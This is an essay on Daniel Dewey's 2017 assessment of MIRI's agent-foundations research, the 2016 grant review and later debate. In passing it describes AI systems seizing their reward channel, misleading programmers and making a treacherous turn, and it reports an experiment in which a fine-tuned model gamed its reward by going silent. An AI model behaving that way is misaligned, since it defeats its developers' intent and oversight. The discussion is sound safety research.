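# Daniel Dewey's 2017 critique of MIRI's highly reliable agent design research

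## What was Dewey assessing, and why did MIRI think it mattered?

Daniel Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that advised the foundation Good Ventures. In July 2017 he published *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He thought this research had only about a 10% chance of proving very helpful for building safe advanced AI, but that someone should still fund some of it.

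The research came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and was among the first groups to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. For its first decade or so, it mainly wrote and ran events about that danger. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) laid out MIRI's plan for this work. One part concerned how to specify good goals, and another how to build systems that tolerate their programmers' errors. The part with the most open questions concerned how to design an agent that would reliably pursue any goal at all. The paper called this part "highly reliable agent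 designs" (HRAD), and it is the only part Dewey's post deals with.

### The four topics

Dewey understood HRAD as an attempt to describe, in "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying" terms, how an agent should reason and make decisions at the most basic level. Ideally, the pieces would combine into one description of an AI system pursuing a goal in the world, without regard to efficiency. Two older ideals show roughly what such a description looks like.

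Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, defines perfect prediction. A predictor sees a string of bits one at a time and guesses the next one. It starts with every computer program that might be generating the string and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, so simpler explanations start with more weight. It discards programs that the data contradict and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, extends this to an agent whose outputs affect its environment and who chooses the output that leads to the most expected reward on each turn. No computer can run either one exactly.

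Soares and Fallenstein did not mind that the definitions were impractical, because they wanted ideals first and practical methods later. They objected that both definitions place the agent outside its world, connected to it only through a channel. A real AI system is a physical part of the world it reasons about. AIXI's reward also arrives through its inputs, so an agent might score very well by seizing control of those inputs and ignoring whatever the reward was supposed to encourage.

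HRAD's work on epistemology, which the 2014 agenda lists as "realistic world-models", aims to find a version of Solomonoff induction that suits an agent inside its environment. This requires specifying which possible worlds contain the agent and what makes one of those worlds simpler than another. Goals are also hard to specify. A designer who wants diamonds can define them by their arrangement of atoms, but the agent's best model of physics may not include atoms. Dewey's version of the topic also includes the possibility that other intelligent agents are simulating the AI system.

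Decision theory is the study of which available action is best. Soares and Fallenstein's example is an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. But the copy must make the same move, so an agent that cooperates does better. A theory that handles this case must also handle a copy written in another programming language, or one that matches the agent only 98% of the time.

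The third topic is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. For example, a sensible person who has not computed some very distant digit of pi would say it has a one in ten chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory permits only 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of pi and the theory assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that its beliefs imply. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, used pi to explain one thing a better theory should deliver: after seeing enough digits, a reasoner should think a 5 as likely as a 3 in some late position, even with no proof that the digits are evenly spread. The probabilities should also fit known logical relations, so that those of claims known to exclude each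 other never add up to more than 1. MIRI had a simple brute-force method for meeting each requirement, but on the surface the two methods were incompatible.

Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves. An AI system that builds a more capable successor cannot check in advance what the successor will do in every situation, because a successor that predictable would not be smarter. It needs a general argument, such as "this system reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound". Work going back to Kurt Gödel in the 1930s shows that a formal system that allows arguments of this kind about itself is inconsistent.

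### The 2016 review

In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI, Dewey spent roughly 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its bearing on safe AI. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy, all on HRAD. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection leaned towards work by newer staff, to show what an additional hire might contribute.

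Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisors. Two of them read each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student gave outside opinions, mainly on how much progress the papers represented. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth item, a result called logical induction, because it had not yet been written up and MIRI asked for confidentiality. The advisors and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

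They concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Open Philanthropy called the second conclusion "particularly tentative", and some advisors thought versions of MIRI's direction could have real value if pursued effectively. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

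Reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy reported that the advisors considered the total output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The word "unsupervised" mattered to the advisors because they expected a supervised student to get considerably more done.

A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar was the exception. They worked with HOL, a formal logic whose proofs software can check, and built a way for it to reason about its own proofs through any number of layers, provided one accepts stronger axioms for each. The work is relevant to problems such as designing an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a particular file. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016),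 the outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the advisors thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research" because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. The other advisor who read it also doubted that the problem would matter in practice, but rated the work about as promising as other safety proposals.

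Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be built on logic. He explained that MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for stating claims like "this program outputs 7". He did not accept that rules of thumb solve the problem, because rules that approximate an unworkable method probably will not work well either.

MIRI had also warned beforehand that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not the research had gone well. Soares estimated a 20% chance that outside reviewers would rate "Inductive Coherence" as good, 8% for "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", and 10% for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which turned out to be the one they admired. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had expected reviewers to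 be unimpressed because he thought that progress at this stage meant posing problems clearly, and that any technique fit for real use would have a core so simple that reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves.

If that is right, a cool reception is weak evidence about how much progress MIRI had made, since the work would have received one either way. This argument answers the first finding better than the second, because the judgement about relevance came mainly from the four advisors and from Dewey, who had spent much longer on the question than the outside academics. I think the narrow sample is a bigger limitation. Four of the five items concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned reflection, so the reviewers saw none of MIRI's work on decision theory or world-models.

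The fifth result, logical induction, complicates the verdict on progress. It combines the two methods that had seemed incompatible, and MIRI (2016) replied that two of the papers reviewers had dismissed led directly to it. MIRI (2017) called it the organisation's biggest news of the year. Open Philanthropy had seen the result presented when it made its decision, but had no paper to study.

Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 rather than the alternative of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. The staff felt that one could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They gave the smaller sum partly because they doubted their own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic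 of the advisors. The staff also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and they promised to write more about the research itself, which Dewey's post later did for HRAD.

### The case for HRAD

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp account of why it gave HRAD such priority. He and his colleagues put more than 100 hours into writing down detailed arguments, and none of them captured MIRI's views well or persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff. So he fell back on a simpler case, in wording that he shared with Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. It runs roughly as follows:

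1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once they are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, people do not know what they are doing, and will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
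4. Without such a description, then, people will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe, and the right way to proceed is to understand the subject deeply, starting with that description.

Soares and Fallenstein explained the second premise with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No machine can search the whole tree, but without Shannon's idea, a programmer would struggle to explain why any practical shortcut should be trusted. MIRI wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practice has come before theory in many fields, but claimed that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill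 people.

Dewey saw this as an argument for basic science, which he thought had an outstanding record, citing Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing. That record supports foundational research on AI in general, but it gives much less reason to choose HRAD's four topics in particular. A list of famous successes also leaves out the foundational programmes that led nowhere.

Dewey accepted much of MIRI's case. He agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI system should reason, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave. He also agreed about the scale of the impact, and that certain systems will reach a point after which nobody can intervene. He accepted the third premise only in part, agreeing that some plausible kinds of mistake would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried if they lack "some kind of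 description" of what an advanced AI system is doing that makes them confident it is aligned. Such a description could be quite unlike the one HRAD research was meant to produce.

In his 2016 comments, Soares saw no disagreement with the advisors about the default outcome, in which people build the first smarter-than-human systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. But he thought such systems would be much harder to align than the advisors expected, and he was more optimistic than they were that basic research could change what kind of system comes first.

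### Soares's reply

Dewey published the post as what he called an "unambiguous snapshot of my beliefs at a particular point in time" so that others could respond to it, rather than keep revising it in private. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff had commented on an earlier version, and some of them contradicted one another. He thought it very likely that parts of the post would turn out to be miscalibrated or mistaken, but he could not tell which.

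Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in the comments that the four steps were a decent summary of why MIRI prioritised HRAD, but he reworded the third. He claimed that designers can make many mistakes early on that look small but leave the finished system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing its length at the front. Decades later, that choice is still a major source of security holes.

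He did not expect most serious flaws to end in catastrophe. He wrote that the most likely result is a system that does not work, and that another likely result is a system so misaligned that its developers can see they must not deploy it. If a safety-conscious team asked how its project would fail, MIRI would point to two scenarios: the team never manages to build general AI, or it can tell that its system is misaligned but cannot find a fix in any reasonable time. He also did not think the code had to be free of bugs or proven safe.

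In Dewey's version of the argument, the danger is a small error that nobody notices, whereas Soares thought the danger was largely that developers would see a problem but not have enough time to work out the theory needed to solve it. He thought that ways of directing a system's reasoning at the right problems would be particularly hard to improvise late in development.

He also gave less weight than Dewey had to "unknown unknowns", the failures nobody has thought of, and said that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that are easy to foresee. Dewey found the account of likely failures helpful, but this last point puzzled him, and he asked for an example or two of foreseeable failures that some HRAD topic would address. He had thought that failure modes were the wrong way to understand HRAD, and Soares's own example seemed to confirm this. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system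 reasoning realistically about the physical world has to cope with it, and had no particular disaster in mind.

*Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (Rice, 2020) quotes Soares on the failures that shaped all of MIRI's choices. A system might push towards extreme solutions, its objective might match the intended one while it is weak but diverge as it grows stronger, or it might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. Soares expected HRAD to help with these "in a gestalt way", by improving people's general understanding of the first such systems, and said that there was usually no simple match between one research problem and one failure. Dewey replied that he wanted to think more before responding.

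Soares's position is coherent, but it makes HRAD hard to assess piece by piece. Nobody can defend work on counterfactual reasoning, for example, by naming the accident it would prevent, so the argument has to rest on whether a better general understanding would reach the people building AI in a form they can use. It is also unclear how complete that understanding has to be. Rice read Soares's answer as a case for becoming less confused, for which even an imprecise theory might be enough. Rice thought Dewey's objections applied to a more ambitious case, in which researchers find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. Five years after Dewey's post, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still found that the way HRAD was supposed to help "has been vague", and that its proponents had sometimes used more than one argument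 or left unclear which one they were making.

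## Why did Dewey doubt that HRAD would help with real AI systems?

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey assumed that HRAD had already "reached a high level of maturity" and estimated the chance that it would then significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time when advanced AI becomes possible. His percentages therefore don't include the chance that the research matures in time. The overall chance that HRAD helps is the product of the two. For example, someone with a credence of 20% that mature HRAD would help, and who gave it a one in four chance of maturing in time, would put the overall chance at 5%.

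Dewey gave HRAD about a 25% chance of being applicable to advanced AI systems. He gave it about a 20% chance of being significantly helpful, after also considering how few AI researchers championed it. This second estimate assumes that people do relatively little other alignment research, and he lowered it to 10% without that assumption.

### Would the theory apply?

Dewey described HRAD as a "complete axiomatic approach". It aims to find axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, chosen because the axioms or the properties that follow from them are desirable. Dewey had four reservations about this approach.

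Dewey could not find a case in which such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or design a system that avoided one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest existing things to HRAD, and neither seemed to have been applicable. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered that a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making. He thought the most likely explanation was that the approach is not very promising, though it was also possible that nobody had tried hard enough. If HRAD were going to apply to advanced systems, he expected some early results to apply to current ones, so he thought successful attempts to apply it to current systems were most likely to raise his credence in it. In the comments, he suggested starting by looking for ways HRAD could show how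 a program like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, might fail. AlphaGo has to judge positions without completing the enormous calculation that would settle them, so in effect it reasons under logical uncertainty.

He also thought it would be extremely difficult to relate the leading AI systems of 2017 to a complete set of axioms. Attempts to describe modern machine learning this way had generally improved understanding of it less than other theory and experiments had.

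Dewey also thought that HRAD's ideals would take too much computation to implement exactly, so engineers would have to approximate them. The approximations might lose most of the properties that made the ideals attractive. He said that he had not gathered evidence about this.

Finally, HRAD's concepts might not match how real AI systems work. For example, saying that a neural network that learns to predict its inputs approximates Solomonoff induction could be correct in theory but useless for understanding how the network works or how it might fail.

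In the comments, Soares largely accepted the point about AIXI but thought it was the wrong precedent. AIXI combines ideas the field already used, such as complexity penalties and tree search, and the combination adds little for someone who knows the parts. He offered Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful basic theory. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and he expected a good model of reasoning under logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

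Bayes is a good example because probability theory comes close to what Dewey said he could not find. It gives axioms for one aspect of reasoning, people accept them largely because the alternatives look irrational, and practitioners use the results. But it mostly helps practitioners choose and justify methods, whereas Dewey was asking for help with a particular system's faults. Soares was unsure whether he and Dewey disagreed about how useful principled justifications are in practice or had only misunderstood each other.

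Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Dewey's post, compared HRAD to the use of temporal logic in software engineering. When several processes share data, they may overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Engineers use temporal logic to state exactly how the processes should behave, for example that any process that asks for a resource will eventually get it. The logic doesn't cover the program's interface or its use of memory, but having a formal model before writing the code makes it much easier to handle shared data correctly. Sotala thought a sophisticated version of HRAD might likewise supply formal requirements for part of an AI system without describing it completely.

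Dewey found the comparison with temporal logic interesting. It shows that a formal theory can be useful without being complete, which weakens his objection to axioms. But people who use temporal logic write the concurrent code themselves and know which parts the formulas describe. Nobody writes the reasoning inside a trained neural network, so a researcher would first have to find the part the theory applies to. Dewey had raised this difficulty about modern machine learning.

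### Few advocates

HRAD also had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than Dewey would expect of a very promising research programme. He thought a reasonable number of outsiders would recognise good basic science even if it did not suit their tastes, and that people who build AI systems would take more interest in work that applied to those systems.

Dewey accepted that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style explained some of the indifference. But the outside reviewers in 2016 had generally described the papers accurately, and he would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews if MIRI had failed to communicate its ideas. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed. People at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on how to specify values and build systems that accept correction, and its founder, Stuart Russell,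 had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

Dewey called the technical advisors' assessment "probably the single biggest data point" in this part of his argument. He had spoken to the outside reviewers only enough to be moderately confident that social factors did not explain their opinions. He knew the advisors much better and thought their views came mostly from technical knowledge and research taste.

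He then raised a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet few professional philosophers championed it. His confidence came mainly from a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated the work seriously, and partly from the absence of good objections. He blamed the lack of advocates on social dynamics and poor communication. He did not explain the lack of support for HRAD as a whole in the same way, because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied it closely and been impressed.

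The counterexample shows that general silence adds little to the argument. The views of a few informed philosophers outweighed their profession's indifference, so the opinions of people who have looked closely are the ones that matter. For HRAD, those people are mostly the four advisors. Decision theory is also one of HRAD's own topics, which the 2016 review left out.

A commenter who had spent four years in machine learning similarly wrote that the wider AI community's response was not very informative, because MIRI's work was "just not on people's radar". Most AI researchers did not know the problems HRAD was trying to solve, whereas philosophers already knew decision theory as a subject. This is a good objection to judging HRAD by its number of advocates, but it does not apply to the advisors' opinions, because they had read the papers.

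Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory, questioned the choice of advisors. All four either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Dai added that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have used similarly sceptical advisors when it considered a grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. Another commenter replied that nobody outside MIRI seemed to know its work better than Christiano, who had first pursued MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning. Dai answered that Open Philanthropy could have looked for advisors on the Agent Foundations Forum, a website for this kind of research, and he named regular contributors such as Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat.

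The reply is convincing about Christiano, because someone who has tried an approach and left it is unlikely to have overlooked it. It is less convincing about the panel as a whole, since Christiano was also the advisor who tended to be most optimistic about MIRI. Dai's candidates would have had their own bias, and Demski and Eisenstat had joined MIRI by the time of the exchange. Still, including one or two of them would have tested whether the other advisors' doubts held up against an informed defence. Dewey's biggest data point is therefore four well-qualified opinions that are not fully independent.

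Dewey gave no formula for getting from 25% to 20%. If HRAD can help only where it applies, the two figures imply that a mature theory that did apply would have about an 80% chance of being significantly helpful. The lack of advocates lowers the total only slightly, presumably because it overlaps with the doubt about whether HRAD would apply. The advisors agreed most firmly that it would not apply to systems like those of the time. The optimism of MIRI's staff raised his estimate. He respected their record on AI risk and thought it would be wrong to give their views as little as a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his.

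### Which case for HRAD does this answer?

Rice and Manheim distinguished four arguments for HRAD, which depend on the research achieving different things. The most modest, "incidental utility", is that HRAD improves understanding of some topics relevant to safety, whether or not other research would do more. "Deconfusion", which Rice had seen in Soares's reply, is the argument that nobody can align advanced AI while people are so confused about minds and agency.

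The other two arguments require an exact theory. In "precise specification", researchers use the theory to build at least one advanced agent from the ground up, so that they understand how it reasons. "Prediction" is much more demanding, because researchers must be able to work out roughly how any agent will behave, including a neural network that nobody understands.

Rice had already read Dewey as objecting to precise specification. Rice and Manheim added that his argument that even an exact theory would not be enough to align real systems might also count against prediction. His worry about approximations applies to building an agent from the theory, while his worries about modern machine learning and mismatched concepts apply to predicting systems that other people have built. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended HRAD on the grounds of prediction, though John Wentworth,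 an independent alignment researcher, did.

Most of this does not count against deconfusion, because AI developers can think more clearly without running an approximation of any axioms. Dewey's point about advocates does count against it, since it is evidence about whether HRAD is good basic science, but that point relies heavily on four people. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, whom Rice and Manheim cite, objects more directly. He thinks an imprecise theory is too many steps removed from a working system to help much with alignment, because each step adds assumptions that may fail. Someone could therefore consistently accept all four of Dewey's reservations and still favour HRAD for the reason Soares gave, but they would need an answer to Shah.

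### Theory and neural networks since 2017

Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017. The strongest systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, as he expected. Richard Ngo (2026) wrote in *What just happened?* that researchers are now much closer to general AI without having learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence. By Dewey's reasoning, this should lower the 25%, unless HRAD-style theory has turned out to be useful for neural networks.

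Several researchers have tried to connect the two. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, treated large language models as practical versions of Solomonoff induction, since both predict the next symbol in a sequence. They used the connection to develop a method for choosing the worked examples in a model's prompt, based on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer. The method improved performance, especially in smaller models. But choosing examples by a model's uncertainty is an old technique in machine learning, and improving prompts does not explain why a model fails.

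Other work supports Dewey's concern about mismatched concepts. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, pointed out that Solomonoff induction predicts one sequence at a time and has no equivalent of training on a dataset. Joining all the training texts into one long sequence does not solve this, because their order may add information absent from the texts themselves. Young's alternative assigns probabilities to many versions of Solomonoff's predictor and updates those probabilities after each text. So in August 2026, theorists were still adjusting the ideal to account for the basic fact that language models are trained on datasets. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) concerns attention, the mechanism that current language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. It describes Solomonoff induction as a useful conceptual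 starting point, but finds no general mathematical equivalence between it and attention.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied the question about approximation on which Dewey had no evidence. They compared an ideal predictor, which gives every possible environment a starting weight, with an approximate predictor whose loss over the whole sequence is higher by a small amount, η bits. Averaged over environments according to their weights, the extra prediction error is no more than about η. In a single environment with weight w, however, the ideal predictor's total error is at most around log(1/w), while the approximate predictor's can be around log(1/w) + η/w.

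The last term can be enormous. In Solomonoff induction, an environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of roughly one in a billion. The ideal predictor's total error there is at most a few dozen, but the approximate predictor's error could reach about a million even if its shortfall is only a thousandth of a bit. For example, a predictor might copy the ideal except after one very rare opening, when it guesses at random for a long time. This adds almost nothing to its average error, because the opening almost never occurs, but its error is very large in an environment that always begins that way.

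This is roughly what Dewey feared. The approximation keeps the ideal's average performance but can lose its guarantee for unusual situations, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Li and Teng's result also helps explain why real language models can do well on benchmarks but badly on rare tasks, and it gives a reason to add more examples of important rare tasks to the training data. However, developers already knew about both the weakness and the remedy.

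*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) has come closest to meeting Dewey's test. It uses Solomonoff induction to show how a common safety measure can fail. Developers often fine-tune a language model by rewarding the outputs they want. Because the reward is imperfect, they also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which it learned by imitating people. But in an unfamiliar situation, even an ideal imitator cannot rule out actions that those people would never take, and simple actions are especially hard for it to rule out. A system seeking reward can therefore switch to simple, high-reward behaviour for a small penalty, even if the people being imitated always behave safely. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

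They then tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model that was close to the state of the art. The fine-tuned model played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Under the looser of two limits on how far it could depart from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score, and the teacher dropped blank lines to fit more of these exchanges into the conversation. Most of the penalty for departing from the original model came at the start, and staying silent added little to it after that, as the theory predicts. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model's teaching 89% of the time.

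So a theory very close to HRAD predicted how a real model would fail, and it helps explain why fine-tuning often optimizes an imperfect reward too strongly, a problem that other researchers had already measured. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not confirmed that the policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple, which the theory's most alarming conclusion depends on, and that their models were too weak to show the full failure. They proposed a fix, an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, but nobody knows a practical way to run it or a faithful approximation. I think the result should modestly raise Dewey's credence, because he asked for examples of prediction and explanation as well as repair. But it is one experiment in an artificial setting, and none of this work has yet repaired a fault in a deployed system.

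Research on agents that are part of their own environment has advanced further as theory. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extended AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. The team, most of whom work at Google, used reflective oracles, a mathematical device that MIRI researchers helped develop so that idealised agents can reason about one another without contradiction. They suggest their agents could serve as a theoretical model of current AI agents, which also predict both actions and observations.

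This is some evidence against Dewey's point about advocates, since researchers at a leading AI company are building on MIRI's results. However, they are mainly interested in how agents learn to cooperate, and they can use those results without endorsing HRAD as safety research. The theory also remains far from practice. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies the need for unlimited computation as the main limitation of MIRI's own version of AIXI, which leaves it unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

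Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, is nevertheless excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks. He thinks MIRI and Christiano both implicitly assumed that understanding intelligence would be useful mainly for building an aligned system from scratch. Developers could instead build general AI with neural networks, much as they would have anyway, and use a better understanding of intelligence to align it. They would then not need to invent a new kind of AI, which now looks like the least plausible part of the original hope. But someone would still have to connect the theory to what happens inside a trained network, and Dewey expected HRAD to fail at that step.

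## Was learning from humans a better bet?

Dewey's 20% estimate assumed that people would do relatively little alignment research apart from HRAD. MIRI thought it very unlikely that other research could make up for a lack of progress on HRAD. Dewey disagreed, mainly because of an approach he called "learning to reason from humans". In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, he was about 75% confident that other research, and this approach especially, looked more promising than HRAD. He drew heavily on Paul Christiano's writing but had a broader family of methods in mind.

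### How the approach was meant to work

Developers usually train an AI system to produce good results, and the system learns whatever way of reasoning produces them. A Go program rewarded for winning learns some method of choosing moves, but nobody has approved that method. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning itself, so that it matches reasoning people demonstrate or is reasoning they approve of.

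He argued that if developers could be confident that this had worked, they could also trust the system's decisions, because a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. For example, if a hospital asked an AI system to shorten its waiting list, a system that searched for whatever scored best might delete patients' names, while one that reasoned as the staff do would look for such loopholes only if the staff would. It could also learn rules of thumb, sanity checks and value judgements that nobody knows how to write as axioms. People make reasonable decisions without knowing which decision theory is correct, and a system that learned from them might do so too.

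Dewey also wanted systems that could assess how reliable their own judgement was. Such a system would consult people more and act more conservatively when it detected that a situation was unfamiliar, that it was unsure what would happen or whether people would approve, or that an action could do serious harm.

Dewey thought neither kind of learning was many orders of magnitude harder than what AI systems could already do, as long as they did not have to imitate human judgement perfectly. He relied on Christiano's argument that even a very crude model of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. Christiano described a "massive crater" of acceptable behaviour surrounding the right behaviour. He argued that a system anywhere in the crater would ask people what to do and avoid manipulating them, so they could correct its remaining errors. Arbital's *Learn policies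 or goals?* makes the related claim that a system might need little data on approval. Once it has confirmed that people approve of actions that lead to outcomes they want, it can infer most of those outcomes by watching how people behave.

Christiano thought that a roughly aligned system would help people find its mistakes. Soares thought nearly the opposite, that small early mistakes could leave a finished system extremely difficult to align. If Soares is right, it isn't safe to start with a system that has only a rough idea of what people want.

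Dewey had two more reasons to prefer learning from humans. It suited the AI research of 2017, so he would have been very surprised if nobody could apply it to early advanced systems. He also expected it to handle unforeseen problems better than HRAD, which relies on researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to make machine learning reliable enough for high confidence, but he thought any approach that learns human preferences would have this problem.

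### Would early failures reveal a need for HRAD?

MIRI's case rested on the danger of building AI without understanding it. Dewey replied that if this does create many unknown problems, some will probably show up as failures in earlier, weaker systems. Researchers who care about aligning advanced AI would then notice that they needed something like HRAD and could turn to it.

Dewey made an exception for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is capable enough to gain by behaving badly. He was fairly sure that some failures of this kind would not appear in earlier systems. He also accepted that the early failures might be too rare, come too late or have no clear connection to HRAD, and he did not know how researchers who gave little thought to advanced AI would respond to them.

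In his reply, Soares expected developers to see that their system was misaligned but run out of time to fix it. An early failure helps only if researchers still have time to develop the missing basic theory, which is slow work. Dewey's argument therefore supports keeping some HRAD research going, so that they don't have to start from nothing.

Dewey gave three reasons for not going above 75%. Aligning a system far more powerful than a human might be much harder if its rules of reasoning were learned rather than formal. Parts of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might be necessary for reliability, though he thought this unlikely. His arguments were also loose, and little work had been done on the subject, so he allowed for problems he had not thought of.

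### From 20% to 10%

The comparison with other research halved Dewey's estimate for HRAD from 20% to about 10%. He did not explain the arithmetic, so what follows is a reconstruction and not his own calculation. If 75% were the chance that other research makes HRAD redundant, and this chance were independent of whether HRAD would otherwise help, the result would be:

0.20 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.05

This is 5%, half of Dewey's figure. To reach 10%, HRAD must still matter in half of the cases where it would have helped on its own. The two chances may be connected. Other research might have only a 50% chance of replacing HRAD in worlds where HRAD would help, and about an 81% chance in the rest, for an overall chance of 75%. This would fit Dewey's concern that learning from humans might not work reliably without parts of HRAD.

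The other possibility is that success in other research makes HRAD only partly redundant. If the chances are independent and HRAD still helps significantly in a third of the cases where other research succeeds, the total is again 10%. Dewey's wording allows both readings. His 75% was for the claim that other research looks more promising, and a more promising approach may still need help from a less promising one.

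Dewey wrote that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD and more pessimistic about technical alignment research as a whole. But even if learning from humans failed completely and nothing replaced it, his estimate for HRAD would only return to 20%. To go higher, he would also need new reasons to think that HRAD applies to real systems.

### Had anyone tested the alternative?

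Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Some people, including MIRI staff, had looked at Christiano's ideas without writing down their objections, so each might think the problems they saw were manageable without knowing how many other problems existed. Dai considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising, but thought it was much too early to use it as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

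Christiano agreed that discussion would turn up more problems. But he was already writing code and pseudocode, which gave critics something specific to criticize, and he expected MIRI to face many of the same problems once its plans were as concrete. Solomonoff induction, for example, has reliability problems much like those of machine learning, because a hypothesis can fit everything seen so far and then fail catastrophically. He thought researchers should focus on problems that both approaches share, and Dai said this made sense.

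Christiano and Dai disagreed about how much the two approaches share. Christiano's plan involved breaking a hard task into steps that a person could carry out. He argued that MIRI had to break thinking into even simpler steps that a computer could follow, so a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his. Dai was unconvinced because MIRI's solution might have an agent search for the action with the highest utility, which would not help a person who cannot state their own utility function.

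Dai also doubted that human-approved AI could compete. If overseers reject a powerful technique because it might be dangerous, a rival who does not care about safety can still use it. He thought HRAD might at least draw mainstream research towards designs that people understand. Christiano wanted his systems to be competitive but said his approach did not strictly require it. He added that a fair comparison should hold both approaches to the same goal. Another commenter thought both would very likely face a large trade-off between safety and performance.

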